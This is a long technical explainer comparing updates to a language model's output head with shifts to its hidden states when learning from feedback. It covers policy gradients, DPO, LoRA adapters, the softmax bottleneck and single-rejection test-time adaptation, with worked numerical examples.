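# Updating the Language-Model Head or the Hidden States When a Model Learns from Feedback

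## What are the head and the hidden states, and how does feedback change them?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Most of the computation turns the text into lists of numbers called hidden states. The last matrix, called the language-model head, then turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

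Developers improve these models with feedback, which may come from a user who rejects an answer, a rater who prefers one of two replies, or a program that checks a sum and returns a score. They can use it to change the head, shift the hidden states, or alter the weights of the layers that produce those states. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared changing the head with shifting the hidden state directly, with updates made during a conversation. Most other evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and preference training experiments, which bear only indirectly on the choice among these options because they had other purposes.

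### One token's path through the model

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens. The model then looks up the vector for each token, such as "is", in the input embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. The length of each vector, d, is the model's width. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early experiment in training language models on human choices, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, 36 layers, a width of 1,280 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

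The vector then goes through the layers one after another. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer l as a sum, which in slightly simpler notation is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here aₗ is the output of the layer's attention part, and fₗ is the output of its feed-forward part. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "is" gets information about France. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the feed-forward part as working on each position alone. Each part adds its output to the running vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state.

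After the last layer comes a normalisation step, which rescales the vector. The result is the final hidden state, h, and it is the only thing the head receives. The head is a matrix W with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*,

z = Wh

The vector z holds one score, or logit, per token. To get the logit of " Paris", one multiplies the entries of its row by the matching entries of h and adds up the products, so a token scores high when its row points the same way as h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

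p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave them exactly as they were, since only the differences between logits count.

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x:

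π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over responses the policy. Feedback usually concerns a complete response, while the head and the hidden states act on one token at a time. This product of token probabilities connects the two.

Other language models also split into a head and a body (all the layers below the head). *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that competing architectures differ in their hidden layers but share the same output, a single linear map followed by a softmax. The width is also usually far smaller than the vocabulary. In the GPT-2 model above, the head has about 64 million entries and the final hidden state has 1,280.

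### Three things people mean by "updating the hidden states"

A head update changes W to W + ΔW and leaves the body unchanged. "Updating the hidden states" is a looser phrase that covers three quite different operations.

One way to change the hidden state is a final-state shift. The program computes h as usual, then adds a vector δ just before the head, so the logits become W(h + δ) and all the model's weights stay the same. Wei and colleagues use "modifying the hidden state" in this sense, and their code adds δ by intercepting the input to the head.

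A steering vector also leaves the weights unchanged, but it is added earlier in the computation. At a chosen layer l, the program replaces hₗ with hₗ + v, and the remaining layers process the altered vector. The head therefore receives the output of those layers rather than h + v, and attention can carry the effect to later positions in the text. A final-state shift is the special case in which no layers remain.

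A body update changes the weights of the layers that compute the hidden states. Unlike adding a fixed vector to the hidden states, this changes them by an amount that depends on the input. For example, a body update might change h a lot for prompts about arithmetic and hardly at all for prompts about cooking. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights updates the body and the head at the same time.

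Hidden states also change without any learning, since each new token produces new ones. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two cases by whether feedback, or other information from the inputs, modifies a stored state that the running system then uses again. Their definition excludes hidden states that merely change as the model processes a text, but it includes a vector δ computed from a user's rejection and applied to the next attempt.

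### From a verdict to a training signal

The plainest kind of feedback is a number. A reward r(x, y) grades the response y to the prompt x. In one of the set-ups of Wei and colleagues, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and returns +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. In another, a second language model acts as judge and returns any value between −1 and +1. Training on rewards aims to raise the expected reward

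J = E[ r(x, y) ]

which is the average reward over the responses that the model would give, each weighted by its probability.

Humans are not very good at handing out such numbers. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that raters struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and asked them instead to pick the best of four responses. The common form today is a preference pair: a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt. The usual assumption about such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also adopt:

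P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Raters pick the better of two responses more reliably when the gap in reward between the responses is larger. Developers can therefore estimate rewards from raters' choices by collecting many choices and fitting a reward model, a separate network whose scores make those choices likely. They then use its scores in place of the raters' judgments.

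Given a reward, the next step is to find out how the model's parameters should move. One cannot simply differentiate the reward, because between the parameters and the reward lies a random draw of discrete tokens. The way around this is to write J as a sum over all responses of π(y | x) times r(x, y), and to use the fact that the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. That gives the policy gradient:

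∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

In practice, we sample some responses and make those with positive reward more likely and those with negative reward less likely, each in proportion to the size of its reward. REINFORCE is the classic algorithm built on this formula. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, is a later, related algorithm that limits how much each step changes the model.

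Left to itself, this procedure can push a model a long way from where it started. A KL penalty charges for the distance:

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The updated policy π is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for making its responses more probable than the earlier policy π₀ did. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from π₀ can score highly with text no human would want. They also used it to keep responses varied and coherent. Rafailov and colleagues set π₀ to the model before preference training, so it stays fixed. Wei and colleagues instead use the policy from the previous turn of the conversation, so π₀ changes as the policy is updated.

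Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can solve the equation for r and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, and there only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt appears, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

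L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against π₀. The update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

No formula in this family specifies which numbers inside the model should move. The parameters enter only through π, and π depends on all of them. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer, supplies a direction for each. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at one position. Murugan gives the two quantities that follow from it at the top of the model:

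gradient for the head: g hᵀ

gradient for the final hidden state: Wᵀ g

A head update moves the head a step against its gradient, and a final-state shift does the same to the hidden state. Backpropagation can also carry the hidden state's gradient back through the normalisation and the layers to give a steering vector at a chosen depth or a change to the body's weights. All of these changes are computed from the same g.

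### Adapters and shared matrices

Changing a large weight matrix in full is expensive, so many experiments use a low-rank adapter instead. The method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. They froze the original matrix W₀ and added a trainable product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small and can be as low as one or two. For a square matrix with GPT-3's width of 12,288, a full update has about 151 million entries and a rank-one adapter has 24,576. B starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, one can add BA to W₀ so that running the model takes no extra computation, and subtract it later to recover the original.

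LoRA can be applied to either the body or the head, so knowing that a model was trained with LoRA is not enough to know which one changed. Hu and colleagues put their adapters on the attention matrices, which are part of the body, while Wei and colleagues put a rank-one adapter on the head.

Tied embeddings also make it harder to separate the head from the hidden states. A model's input table maps tokens to vectors, and its output matrix W, which has the same shape, maps vectors to token scores. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended using one matrix for both, which saves parameters. In a tied model, editing W therefore also edits the input table. This changes the vectors entering the first layer and can change every hidden state above them, so the edit is no longer a pure head update. An adapter that acts only on the output side avoids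 this unless it is merged into the shared matrix.

Whether a model ties its embeddings depends largely on its size. Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models, where the embeddings make up much of the total. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the Qwen3 family ties embeddings in its models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but not in those with 8 billion or more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the families that tie, and DeepSeek-V3 among the large models that do not.

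### How long a change lasts

During training, the developer computes an update from many examples and saves the new weights, which every later user gets. A test-time update happens while the model is in use, is often based on a single response, and may be discarded minutes later. In Wei and colleagues' main experiments, if the model's answer to a problem is rejected, the program applies an update and the model tries again, for at most ten turns. The program discards everything the updates changed before the next problem.

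Niu and colleagues call this pattern episodic and contrast it with continual updating, in which the system carries the changed state from one input to the next. Resetting keeps a bad update from harming unrelated work, but it also discards useful updates. They do not count feedback that a company logs and uses in a later training run as test-time learning, since the running system never benefits from it.

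How long an update lasts is a separate choice from which part of the model it changes. A developer can keep a head update permanently or discard a body update after one conversation. Both the duration and the amount of feedback matter when interpreting the evidence, because a permanent change computed from thousands of preference pairs carries different risks from a temporary change computed from one rejection, even when both modify the same matrix.

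A single rejection gives one reward and one gradient at the logits, which can be used to update the head, a vector added to the hidden states, or the weights of the body. Each of these updates can make the rejected response less likely the next time the same prompt comes up. They may differ in which responses become more likely instead, what happens on other prompts, and how well the model works after ten updates.

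## How does each kind of update change the next-token probabilities?

Suppose a model picks token y and a user rejects it. Making y less likely means lowering log p(y), so log p(y) itself can serve as the loss. By the softmax formula it equals the logit of y minus the logarithm of Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), and its gradient with respect to the logits is

g = e − p

Here p is the vector of current probabilities, and e is a vector with a 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. REINFORCE with a reward of −1 gives the same gradient. If the logits could be updated directly, a step of size η against g would lower the logit of y by η(1 − p(y)) and raise the logit of every other token v by ηp(v), so the other tokens that were already likely would gain the most.

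The logits exist for only one token, though, so a lasting change has to go into W or into a vector added to h. The gradient for the head is g hᵀ, which makes the head update ΔW = −η(e − p)hᵀ. In another context, with final hidden state h', this changes the logits by

head update: Δz' = ΔW h' = −η (h·h') (e − p)

Godey and Artzi give the same step with the opposite sign, because they study training that raises the probability of an observed token.

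The gradient for the final hidden state is Wᵀg, so the shift is δ = −ηWᵀ(e − p), and the logits change by

final-state shift: Δz' = Wδ = −η WWᵀ(e − p)

This change does not depend on h'. Both formulas are exact for a step of any size, because the logits are linear in either W or h when the other is fixed.

The head formula depends on the context only through h·h', which measures how similar the two hidden states are. A context with a similar state gets nearly the full change, while one whose state is at right angles gets none. In the shift formula, WWᵀ is a table of dot products between the head's token vectors, so a change to one token carries over to tokens with similar vectors. Wᵀ(e − p) is the rejected token's vector minus the probability-weighted average of all token vectors, so the shift δ moves h away from the rejected token and towards that average.

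### A worked example with three tokens

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens with head vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). A points in a similar direction to B and is at a right angle to C. The hidden state h = (2, 0) gives logits of 2, 1.6 and 0, and so probabilities of 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075.

The user rejects A, so e − p is (0.446, −0.371, −0.075). To compare the two updates fairly, we scale both so that the probability of A falls to 0.364. This takes a step size of 0.25 for the head update and about 2.95 for the shift. The shift moves the hidden state from (2, 0) to about (1.56, 0.88).

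| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context h = (2, 0), before | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 |
| after the head update | 0.364 | 0.553 | 0.083 |
| after the final-state shift | 0.364 | 0.452 | 0.184 |
| Context h' = (0, 2), before | 0.085 | 0.284 | 0.631 |
| after the head update | 0.085 | 0.284 | 0.631 |
| after the final-state shift | 0.029 | 0.177 | 0.795 |

The head update gives nearly all of A's lost probability to B, the runner-up. The shift gives more than half of it to C, because B's vector resembles A's, so moving away from A limits B's gain. Lowering only A's logit would preserve the ratio between B and C and leave them at 0.529 and 0.107. This result is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective when A has a negative reward and the other tokens have a reward of zero. Compared with this optimum, the head update gives too much probability to B, while the shift gives too much to C and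 has the larger error.

In the context h' = (0, 2), the head update leaves the probabilities unchanged because h·h' is zero. The hidden-state shift cuts A's probability to about a third of its earlier value, even though the feedback wasn't about that context. B's probability also falls, despite a slight rise in its logit, because C's logit rises much more.

The shift multiplies the odds of C against A by about 3.7 in every context. The head update multiplies the odds of B against A by 2.26 at h and by 1.50 in a context such as (1, 1), where the dot product with h is half as large. It leaves them unchanged at (0, 2), where the dot product is zero. When the dot product is negative, the effect reverses. At (−1, 1), the head update raises the probability of the rejected token A from 0.094 to 0.122.

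### Which contexts and tokens an update reaches

Real vocabularies contain many near-synonyms, and the two updates treat them in opposite ways. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training the head alone affects responses that were not in the training data. Reduced to a single rejected token y, their result is that the log-probability of token u in another context changes by about −η(h·h')ρ, with

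ρ = 1[u = y] − p(u) − p'(y) + p·p'

The first term is 1 if u and y are the same token and 0 otherwise, and p' is the distribution in the other context. For the rejected token y, ρ is positive, so y also becomes less likely in similar contexts. For a different token, ρ tends to be negative when each token is likely in the context where the other appeared, as is often true of synonyms. If "yes" has a probability of 0.5 and "sure" 0.3 in two similar contexts, rejecting "yes" makes "sure" more likely in both, although a user who objected to the model agreeing probably wanted neither.

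A preference pair gives an even narrower head update. If the preferred and rejected responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the two p terms cancel, and the update changes only those two tokens' rows. Razin and colleagues proved that such training, with fixed hidden states, never changes how the model's implicit reward ranks two tokens absent from the training pairs. The implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the updated probability over the original one. A final-state shift computed from the same pair is proportional to the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so it raises the logit of every token that resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one, even if that token was absent from the feedback.

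Their experiment on longer responses used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses as preferred and four disagreeing ones as rejected, then trained four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on the pairs. The implicit rewards ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases of those responses they ranked the correct one higher only about 2% of the time, far below chance. These runs trained all the weights, so they don't isolate the effect of a head update, but the problem that the head formula predicts evidently persisted when the body could change as well.

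The shift has the opposite problem, because it also affects related tokens that nobody rejected. Godey and Artzi examined how the gradient changes as it passes through the heads of GPT-2 models, using the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the target was "Wayne", part of the signal went to "Rooney", "Bruce", "Detroit" and "Michigan", and spelling variants of "Wayne" received almost as much as the target. When the target was "May", the signal spread to other months, which makes sense, but also to "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem". For "1907", it spread to neighbouring years and to apparently unrelated fragments such as "metry".

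They studied updates that raise these tokens, and a rejection reverses the signs. A final-state shift against "May" would therefore tend to lower "Might" and "Mayhem" too, in every context where the program adds the shift. The list of affected tokens would differ somewhat, because they projected the gradient onto the directions the head can express, whereas WWᵀ also gives more weight to the directions in which the token vectors vary most.

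According to Godey and Artzi, earlier research found that the token vectors of trained models crowd into a narrow cone, so most of them point in roughly the same direction. This shared direction does not worsen the spread. The entries of e − p add up to zero, so a component common to all token vectors cancels when one computes δ. Any such component also adds the same amount to every token's logit afterwards, so only the differences between token vectors affect the probabilities.

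How local a head update is depends on how much the model's final hidden states differ between contexts. If they share a large common component m, the dot product h·h' of any two hidden states contains the term m·m, so a head update acts partly as a fixed bias in all contexts, much as a shift of the hidden states does.

Feedback also usually concerns a whole response. The head update is then a sum over positions, and it changes the logits in a new context by −η Σₜ (hₜ·h')(eₜ − pₜ). Each rejected position contributes in proportion to its similarity to the current one, so the updated matrix works like a small memory of the rejected positions. A single shift vector can't distinguish the positions, because it uses the sum of all the terms eₜ − pₜ, which can cancel.

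In the three-token example, pooling positions almost cancels the shift's effect on A. Suppose the rejected response is A followed by C, with A chosen at hidden state (2, 0) and C at (0, 2). For a small step, the head update lowers log p(A) at the first position exactly as much as when A alone is rejected, because the two states are at right angles. The shift lowers it by 0.111η when A alone is rejected, but by only 0.005η when both tokens are, because moving away from C means moving back towards A. Cancellation should be milder in a real model, which has a thousand dimensions or more, but a long response also has many more positions to pool.

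### When changing the head equals transforming the hidden state

For some changes the distinction disappears. If ΔW = WM for a square matrix M, then

(W + WM)h = W(h + Mh)

and changing the head gives exactly the same logits as applying the linear map I + M to the final hidden state, where I is the identity matrix. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, built a method called LM-Steer on changes of this form. They describe it as a transformation of the head's token vectors, but their code transforms the hidden state, which is faster and leaves the input table alone in models with tied embeddings. For GPT-2 Large, M has about 1.6 million entries, or 0.2% of the model's parameters, while the whole head has 64 million.

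Every linear map on h therefore has an equivalent head update, but few head updates have an equivalent linear map. The single-rejection step −η(e − p)hᵀ has an equivalent map only if some vector m satisfies Wm = e − p, up to a constant added to all logits. With three tokens and two dimensions, such an m exists because two numbers are enough to set the differences among three logits. With 50,000 tokens and 1,280 dimensions, such an m almost never exists.

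Godey and Artzi split the logit gradient into a part of the form Wm and a perpendicular part, which is lost on the way down to the hidden state. On web text, the lost part had 95 to 99% of the gradient's length for GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the gradient's squared length, so the surviving part has roughly 14 to 31% of the original length. This fits the cosine similarities they report between the gradient before and after it passes down to the hidden state, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

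They also moved the logits on batches of 1,024 tokens, either along the full gradient or along the direction that results from updating the hidden states, with the same total movement in both cases. The hidden-state direction was orders of magnitude less efficient at reducing the loss, though the gap was smaller in wider models. At the position where a rejection occurred, a head update moves the logits exactly along the full gradient, so the test amounts to a comparison of the two updates there. It favours the head, but only as a way of changing the probability of a particular token. A user who rejects an answer seldom cares about one token, and a larger step can make up for a less efficient direction.

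If one trains M itself by gradient descent, the gradient for it is Wᵀg hᵀ, and one step changes the logits in another context by

linear map: Δz' = −η (h·h') WWᵀ(e − p)

This combines the two earlier formulas. The change fades in dissimilar contexts, as with a head update, and spreads to related tokens, as with a shift. In the example, a map trained against A could reproduce the shift's 0.452 and 0.184 at h and would leave the context (0, 2) unchanged.

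Han and colleagues compared their linear map with a "soft blacklist", which learns a fixed offset for each token's logit and applies it in every context. They report that adding a learned vector to the hidden state has a similar effect. The linear map and the soft blacklist both learned from labelled text rather than from rejections. On 10,000 harmless prompts, GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.089 with the linear map and 0.154 with the fixed offsets, although the offsets gave more fluent text. When the aim was to continue negative prompts in a positive tone, the linear map succeeded 41% of the time and the offsets 26%, and the map's text was also much more fluent.

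Since a shift can produce only some of the offsets that a soft blacklist can, these results suggest that adjusting the change to the context helps. Han and colleagues also proved that a linear map can turn one style of text into another, but their proof assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of random process, and it replaces the softmax with a linear formula.

### What the softmax bottleneck rules out

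Shifting the hidden state h by δ adds Wδ to the logits. *SLOT* (2025) calls Wδ the logit modulation vector. Because W has d columns, Wδ lies in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary. The same limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, applies to the logits as h varies.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) stated the limit in terms of a matrix of the true log-probabilities of all next tokens, with one row per context. The rank of this matrix is the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others. If d is smaller than the rank minus one, the model's distribution is wrong in at least one context, whatever its parameters are. The paper hypothesized that the matrix for natural language has a very high rank.

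Adding a fourth token, D = (0.5, 0.5), halfway between A and C, illustrates the limit. Its logit is the average of theirs for any h, so p(D) is the square root of the product p(A)p(C). D can tie for the highest probability but never hold it alone. If a user rejects D, no change to h can make D rare while A and C both stay common, but a head update can do so by changing D's row.

Real models have such dependencies. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) cites earlier research showing that regularities such as word analogies further restrict the possible distributions. For instance, if the vector of "queen" equals that of "king" minus "man" plus "woman", a shift that raises "king" and "woman" by one unit each and leaves "man" unchanged must raise "queen" by two.

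It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) examined whether language models contain tokens like D that can never rank first, and found that they rarely do. Godey and Artzi proved that even two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context. The token vectors can be placed at different points on a circle, with h pointing at the most likely token's vector. A very short h makes all tokens almost equally likely, a very long one gives that token nearly all the probability, and some length in between gives it the correct probability.

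Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extended this from the top token to a large number of top tokens, and showed that even a randomly initialised head can give them accurate probabilities. Since sampling mostly picks from the top tokens, a shift can change what the model samples more freely than the number of dimensions suggests.

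Measurements on trained models support this for wide models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) froze several language models and trained new heads of limited rank on their hidden states, using about 150 million tokens. Performance began to drop noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fitted a matrix of the model's own rank, with no other constraint, to next-token distributions counted from real text. The fit was good enough that the bottleneck alone could not explain the transformer's errors on that sample, but whether this holds for larger samples is unknown.

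So the limit on what a final hidden state can express seems mild in a model with a width of several thousand. The loss of gradient that Godey and Artzi measured is a separate problem, because one gradient step may point in a poor direction even if there is a shift that gives almost exactly the desired distribution. Some researchers now try to bypass the head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a model with a second pathway for predicting tokens.

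A head update can change the logits in any way in a single context, and independently in up to d contexts whose hidden states are linearly independent. If another context's state is a linear combination of those states, its logit changes must be the same combination of theirs. For example, if an update lowers the log-odds of A against B in contexts with states (2, 0) and (0, 2), it must lower them at (2, 2) by the sum of the two amounts. If the feedback on A is negative in the first two contexts and positive in the third, changing the head alone cannot satisfy it.

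A rank-one update, such as the step against a single rejected token, is even narrower. It has the form b aᵀ, so it changes the logits in every context by the same vector b, scaled by a·h'. A head update also doesn't remove the softmax bottleneck. The new matrix still has d columns, so the update replaces one d-dimensional space of possible logits with another.

### Why changes at earlier layers are different

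A steering vector v added at an earlier layer still affects the logits through W, so the bottleneck applies to it as well, but it first passes through the later layers. For a small v, the logits at the same position change by about W J v, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state at the chosen layer. If v is added to the final hidden state, J is the identity. At an earlier layer, J depends on the text, so the same vector can raise the probability of one token in one context and a different token in another.

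This dependence comes from the nonlinear parts of the layers. For example, a feed-forward unit may pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If its input is −3 in one context and −0.5 in another, a steering vector that adds 1 to the input leaves the output at zero in the first context and raises it to 0.5 in the second. Doubling the vector would raise the second output to 1.5, three times as much. In contrast, a head update's effect on the logits is always linear in h, and a final-state shift's effect on them does not depend on the context. Even a vector added just before the last normalisation has different effects in different contexts, because that step divides by a length that varies with the context.

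A body update adds one more dependence on context. Its training signal starts out as the same Wᵀ(e − p) that defines a final-state shift, and backpropagation turns this into changes to the weights below. For a small step, the logits in another context then change by

body update: Δz' ≈ −η W K Wᵀ(e − p)

where K is a d-by-d matrix that depends on both texts and on all the layers. A fixed shift corresponds to K being the identity, and the trained linear map corresponds to K being h·h' times the identity. In a deep network K can be almost anything. A body update can therefore learn distinctions between contexts that no linear function of the final hidden state can make, but nobody can read off from a dot product which other prompts it will affect.

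Attention creates a difference unrelated to the shape of these functions. In every attention layer, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its own hidden state. A later position compares its query with the keys of earlier positions and takes a weighted average of their values, with more weight on the closest matches. Adding a vector to the hidden state at one position therefore changes that position's keys and values in all the layers above, and every later position may use them.

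Only the head uses the final hidden state, and the logits it produces are used only to pick the next token. In the prompt "The capital of France is", a steering vector added at " France" in a middle layer changes the information the model takes from that word when it processes " is", which could change the answer from " Paris" to something else. A final-state shift at " France" changes only the prediction of the token after " France", which the prompt already supplies, so the shift has no effect on the answer.

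During generation, head updates and final-state shifts affect later tokens only through the tokens chosen. If the program picks the same token it would have picked without the update, the hidden states at the next position are identical. A steering vector would change them even then. Once the program picks a different token, that token becomes input to the model, and everything after it may change. The effects can be large because the update acts at every position. If it changes the chosen token with a probability of just 1% at each step, a 200-token response has an 87% chance of differing from the original. In a mathematics problem, one different digit, or "wait" in place of "so", can change the rest of the solution.

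The difference also affects how much computation an update requires in the middle of a conversation. Programs usually store the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for each new token. These stored values are still correct after a head update or a final-state shift. After a body update, they are out of date because the old weights produced them, so the program has to process the conversation again or continue with a mixture of old and new keys and values.

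## How is a model updated from a single rejection during a conversation?

ROSA (Optimum-Referenced One-Step Adaptation), a method from Wei and colleagues, updates a model using a single response and its rejection. It changes either the head or the final hidden state, and the procedure is otherwise the same.

### From a rejected answer to the next attempt

When the model's answer y to a mathematics problem is wrong, the reward is −1. The program adds the answer to the conversation with a standard message: "Wrong answer, please rethink and try another way of thinking!" The program then updates the model, which tries again. The unmodified models in the experiments received the same messages, so the update was the only difference in treatment.

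ROSA starts from the KL-penalised objective, with the policy that produced the rejected answer as the reference. Nobody has graded the other possible responses, so Wei and colleagues give them all a reward of zero. The optimal policy is then

π̃(y) = π(y) · exp(−1/β) / Z

π̃(y′) = π(y′) / Z for every other response y′

with Z = 1 − (1 − exp(−1/β)) π(y). Z is easy to compute here, because the weight of only one response has changed. With β = 1, a rejected response with a probability of 0.3 drops to 0.14, and another response with a probability of 0.2 rises to 0.25.

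No formula gives the parameters that would produce this policy, so ROSA uses a linear approximation. Let θ be the list of trainable numbers and J the row of derivatives of π(y) with respect to each of them. A small change Δθ alters π(y) by about JΔθ, and ROSA looks for a Δθ that solves

J Δθ = D, where D = π̃(y) − π(y)

This is one equation with thousands of unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. The program picks one by least squares, which means solving JᵀJ Δθ = JᵀD. It uses conjugate gradient, an iterative method that doesn't require storing the large matrix JᵀJ.

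The equation contains only the rejected response. The target policy also specifies how much probability every other response should gain, but the solver doesn't use those amounts. The numbers included in θ determine which responses actually gain probability.

For a head update, θ is a rank-one adapter, which makes the logits Wh + b(a·h). The vector a has d entries, the size of the hidden state, and b has V entries, the size of the vocabulary. For a final-state shift, θ is a vector δ with d entries. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, d is 4,096 and V is 151,936, so the adapter has about 156,000 trainable numbers, or 0.002% of the model, and the shift has 4,096. Wei and colleagues released a separate script for each kind of update.

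### What the solver does with one response

The paper leaves the solution as a linear system, but with only one response the solution can be written out in full. The derivation below uses the paper's equations and takes π(y) to be the product of the token probabilities.

Let s be the gradient of log π(y) with respect to θ, so that J = π(y)sᵀ. Conjugate gradient starts at zero and moves first in the direction JᵀD. Because JᵀJ has rank one, this first move already solves the system exactly, and the solution is

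Δθ = JᵀD / ‖J‖² = s · (D / π(y)) / ‖s‖²

Write c for 1 − exp(−1/β). The formula for the target gives D/π(y) = −c(1 − π(y)) / (1 − cπ(y)), which is very close to −c when π(y) is tiny, as it is for any long answer. So

Δθ ≈ −c s / ‖s‖²

To first order, the log-probability of the rejected response changes by s·Δθ = −c. At β = 1 it falls by 0.63, whether θ is a shift, an adapter on the head or any other set of parameters. The step size η in the earlier formulas for the two updates is now c/‖s‖², so the solver automatically scales both updates to have the same effect on the rejected response, as was done by hand for A in the three-token example. This step size also makes the adapter's fixed scaling factor, which Wei and colleagues set to 8, irrelevant to the first step, because a larger factor leads to a proportionally smaller change in the parameters.

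What differs between the two updates is the effect on everything else. For another response y′ to a prompt x′, with gradient s′, the change is

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ −c (s′·s) / (s·s)

The ratio is 1 for the rejected response itself. For any other response, it measures how much that response's gradient overlaps with the rejected response's gradient. The overlap depends on which parameters the program is allowed to change.

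The step has the same direction as a REINFORCE step with a reward of −1. The KL penalty doesn't change the direction, because its gradient is zero where the new and old policies are the same. Wei and colleagues compared ROSA with a direct policy-gradient step from a single response, and attributed ROSA's higher accuracy to its target policy. But by their equations, plain gradient steps for the two methods differ only in length, so the difference in accuracy may be mostly because the direct steps were the wrong size.

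β has less influence than the target suggests. Wei and colleagues tested values from 0.25 to 1.75. At 0.25 the target cuts the rejected response to 2% of its earlier probability, and at 1.75 to 56%. But c only ranges from 0.98 to 0.44, and it can never exceed 1. This may be part of the reason why they found that the final accuracy hardly depended on β.

A reward r changes the log-probability by about exp(r/β) − 1, which has no such limit when r is positive. In one variant, Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.6 grade answers on a five-level scale, on which a wrong answer can get partial credit. In one example, a triangle has sides 7, 10 and x², and the correct whole numbers for x are 2, 3 and 4. A response that derives these values properly but copies them out as 2, 3 and 5 gets +0.5. At β = 1, the update raises the log-probability of this wrong answer by 0.65, while a reward of −0.5 would lower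 it by 0.39. At β = 0.25, the changes would be +6.4 and −0.86, and a first-order approximation is no longer reliable for a step as large as 6.4.

### Why the exact response hardly matters

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens with an average probability of 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Lowering the answer's natural log-probability by 0.63 roughly halves that probability, which makes no practical difference because the model would almost never write the same 500 tokens again. Spread over all the tokens, this change lowers the average token probability from 0.9 to 0.899.

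These numbers assume that the program multiplies the token probabilities, but Wei and colleagues do not specify how they compute the probability of a long response. Direct multiplication is impractical because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, and at 0.9 per token the product becomes that small after about 1,000 tokens. If the program used the average token probability instead, the same target would push the typical token from 0.9 to below 0.78, and the log-probability of the whole answer would fall by about 73 instead of 0.63. The step would be in the same direction but more than a hundred times larger.

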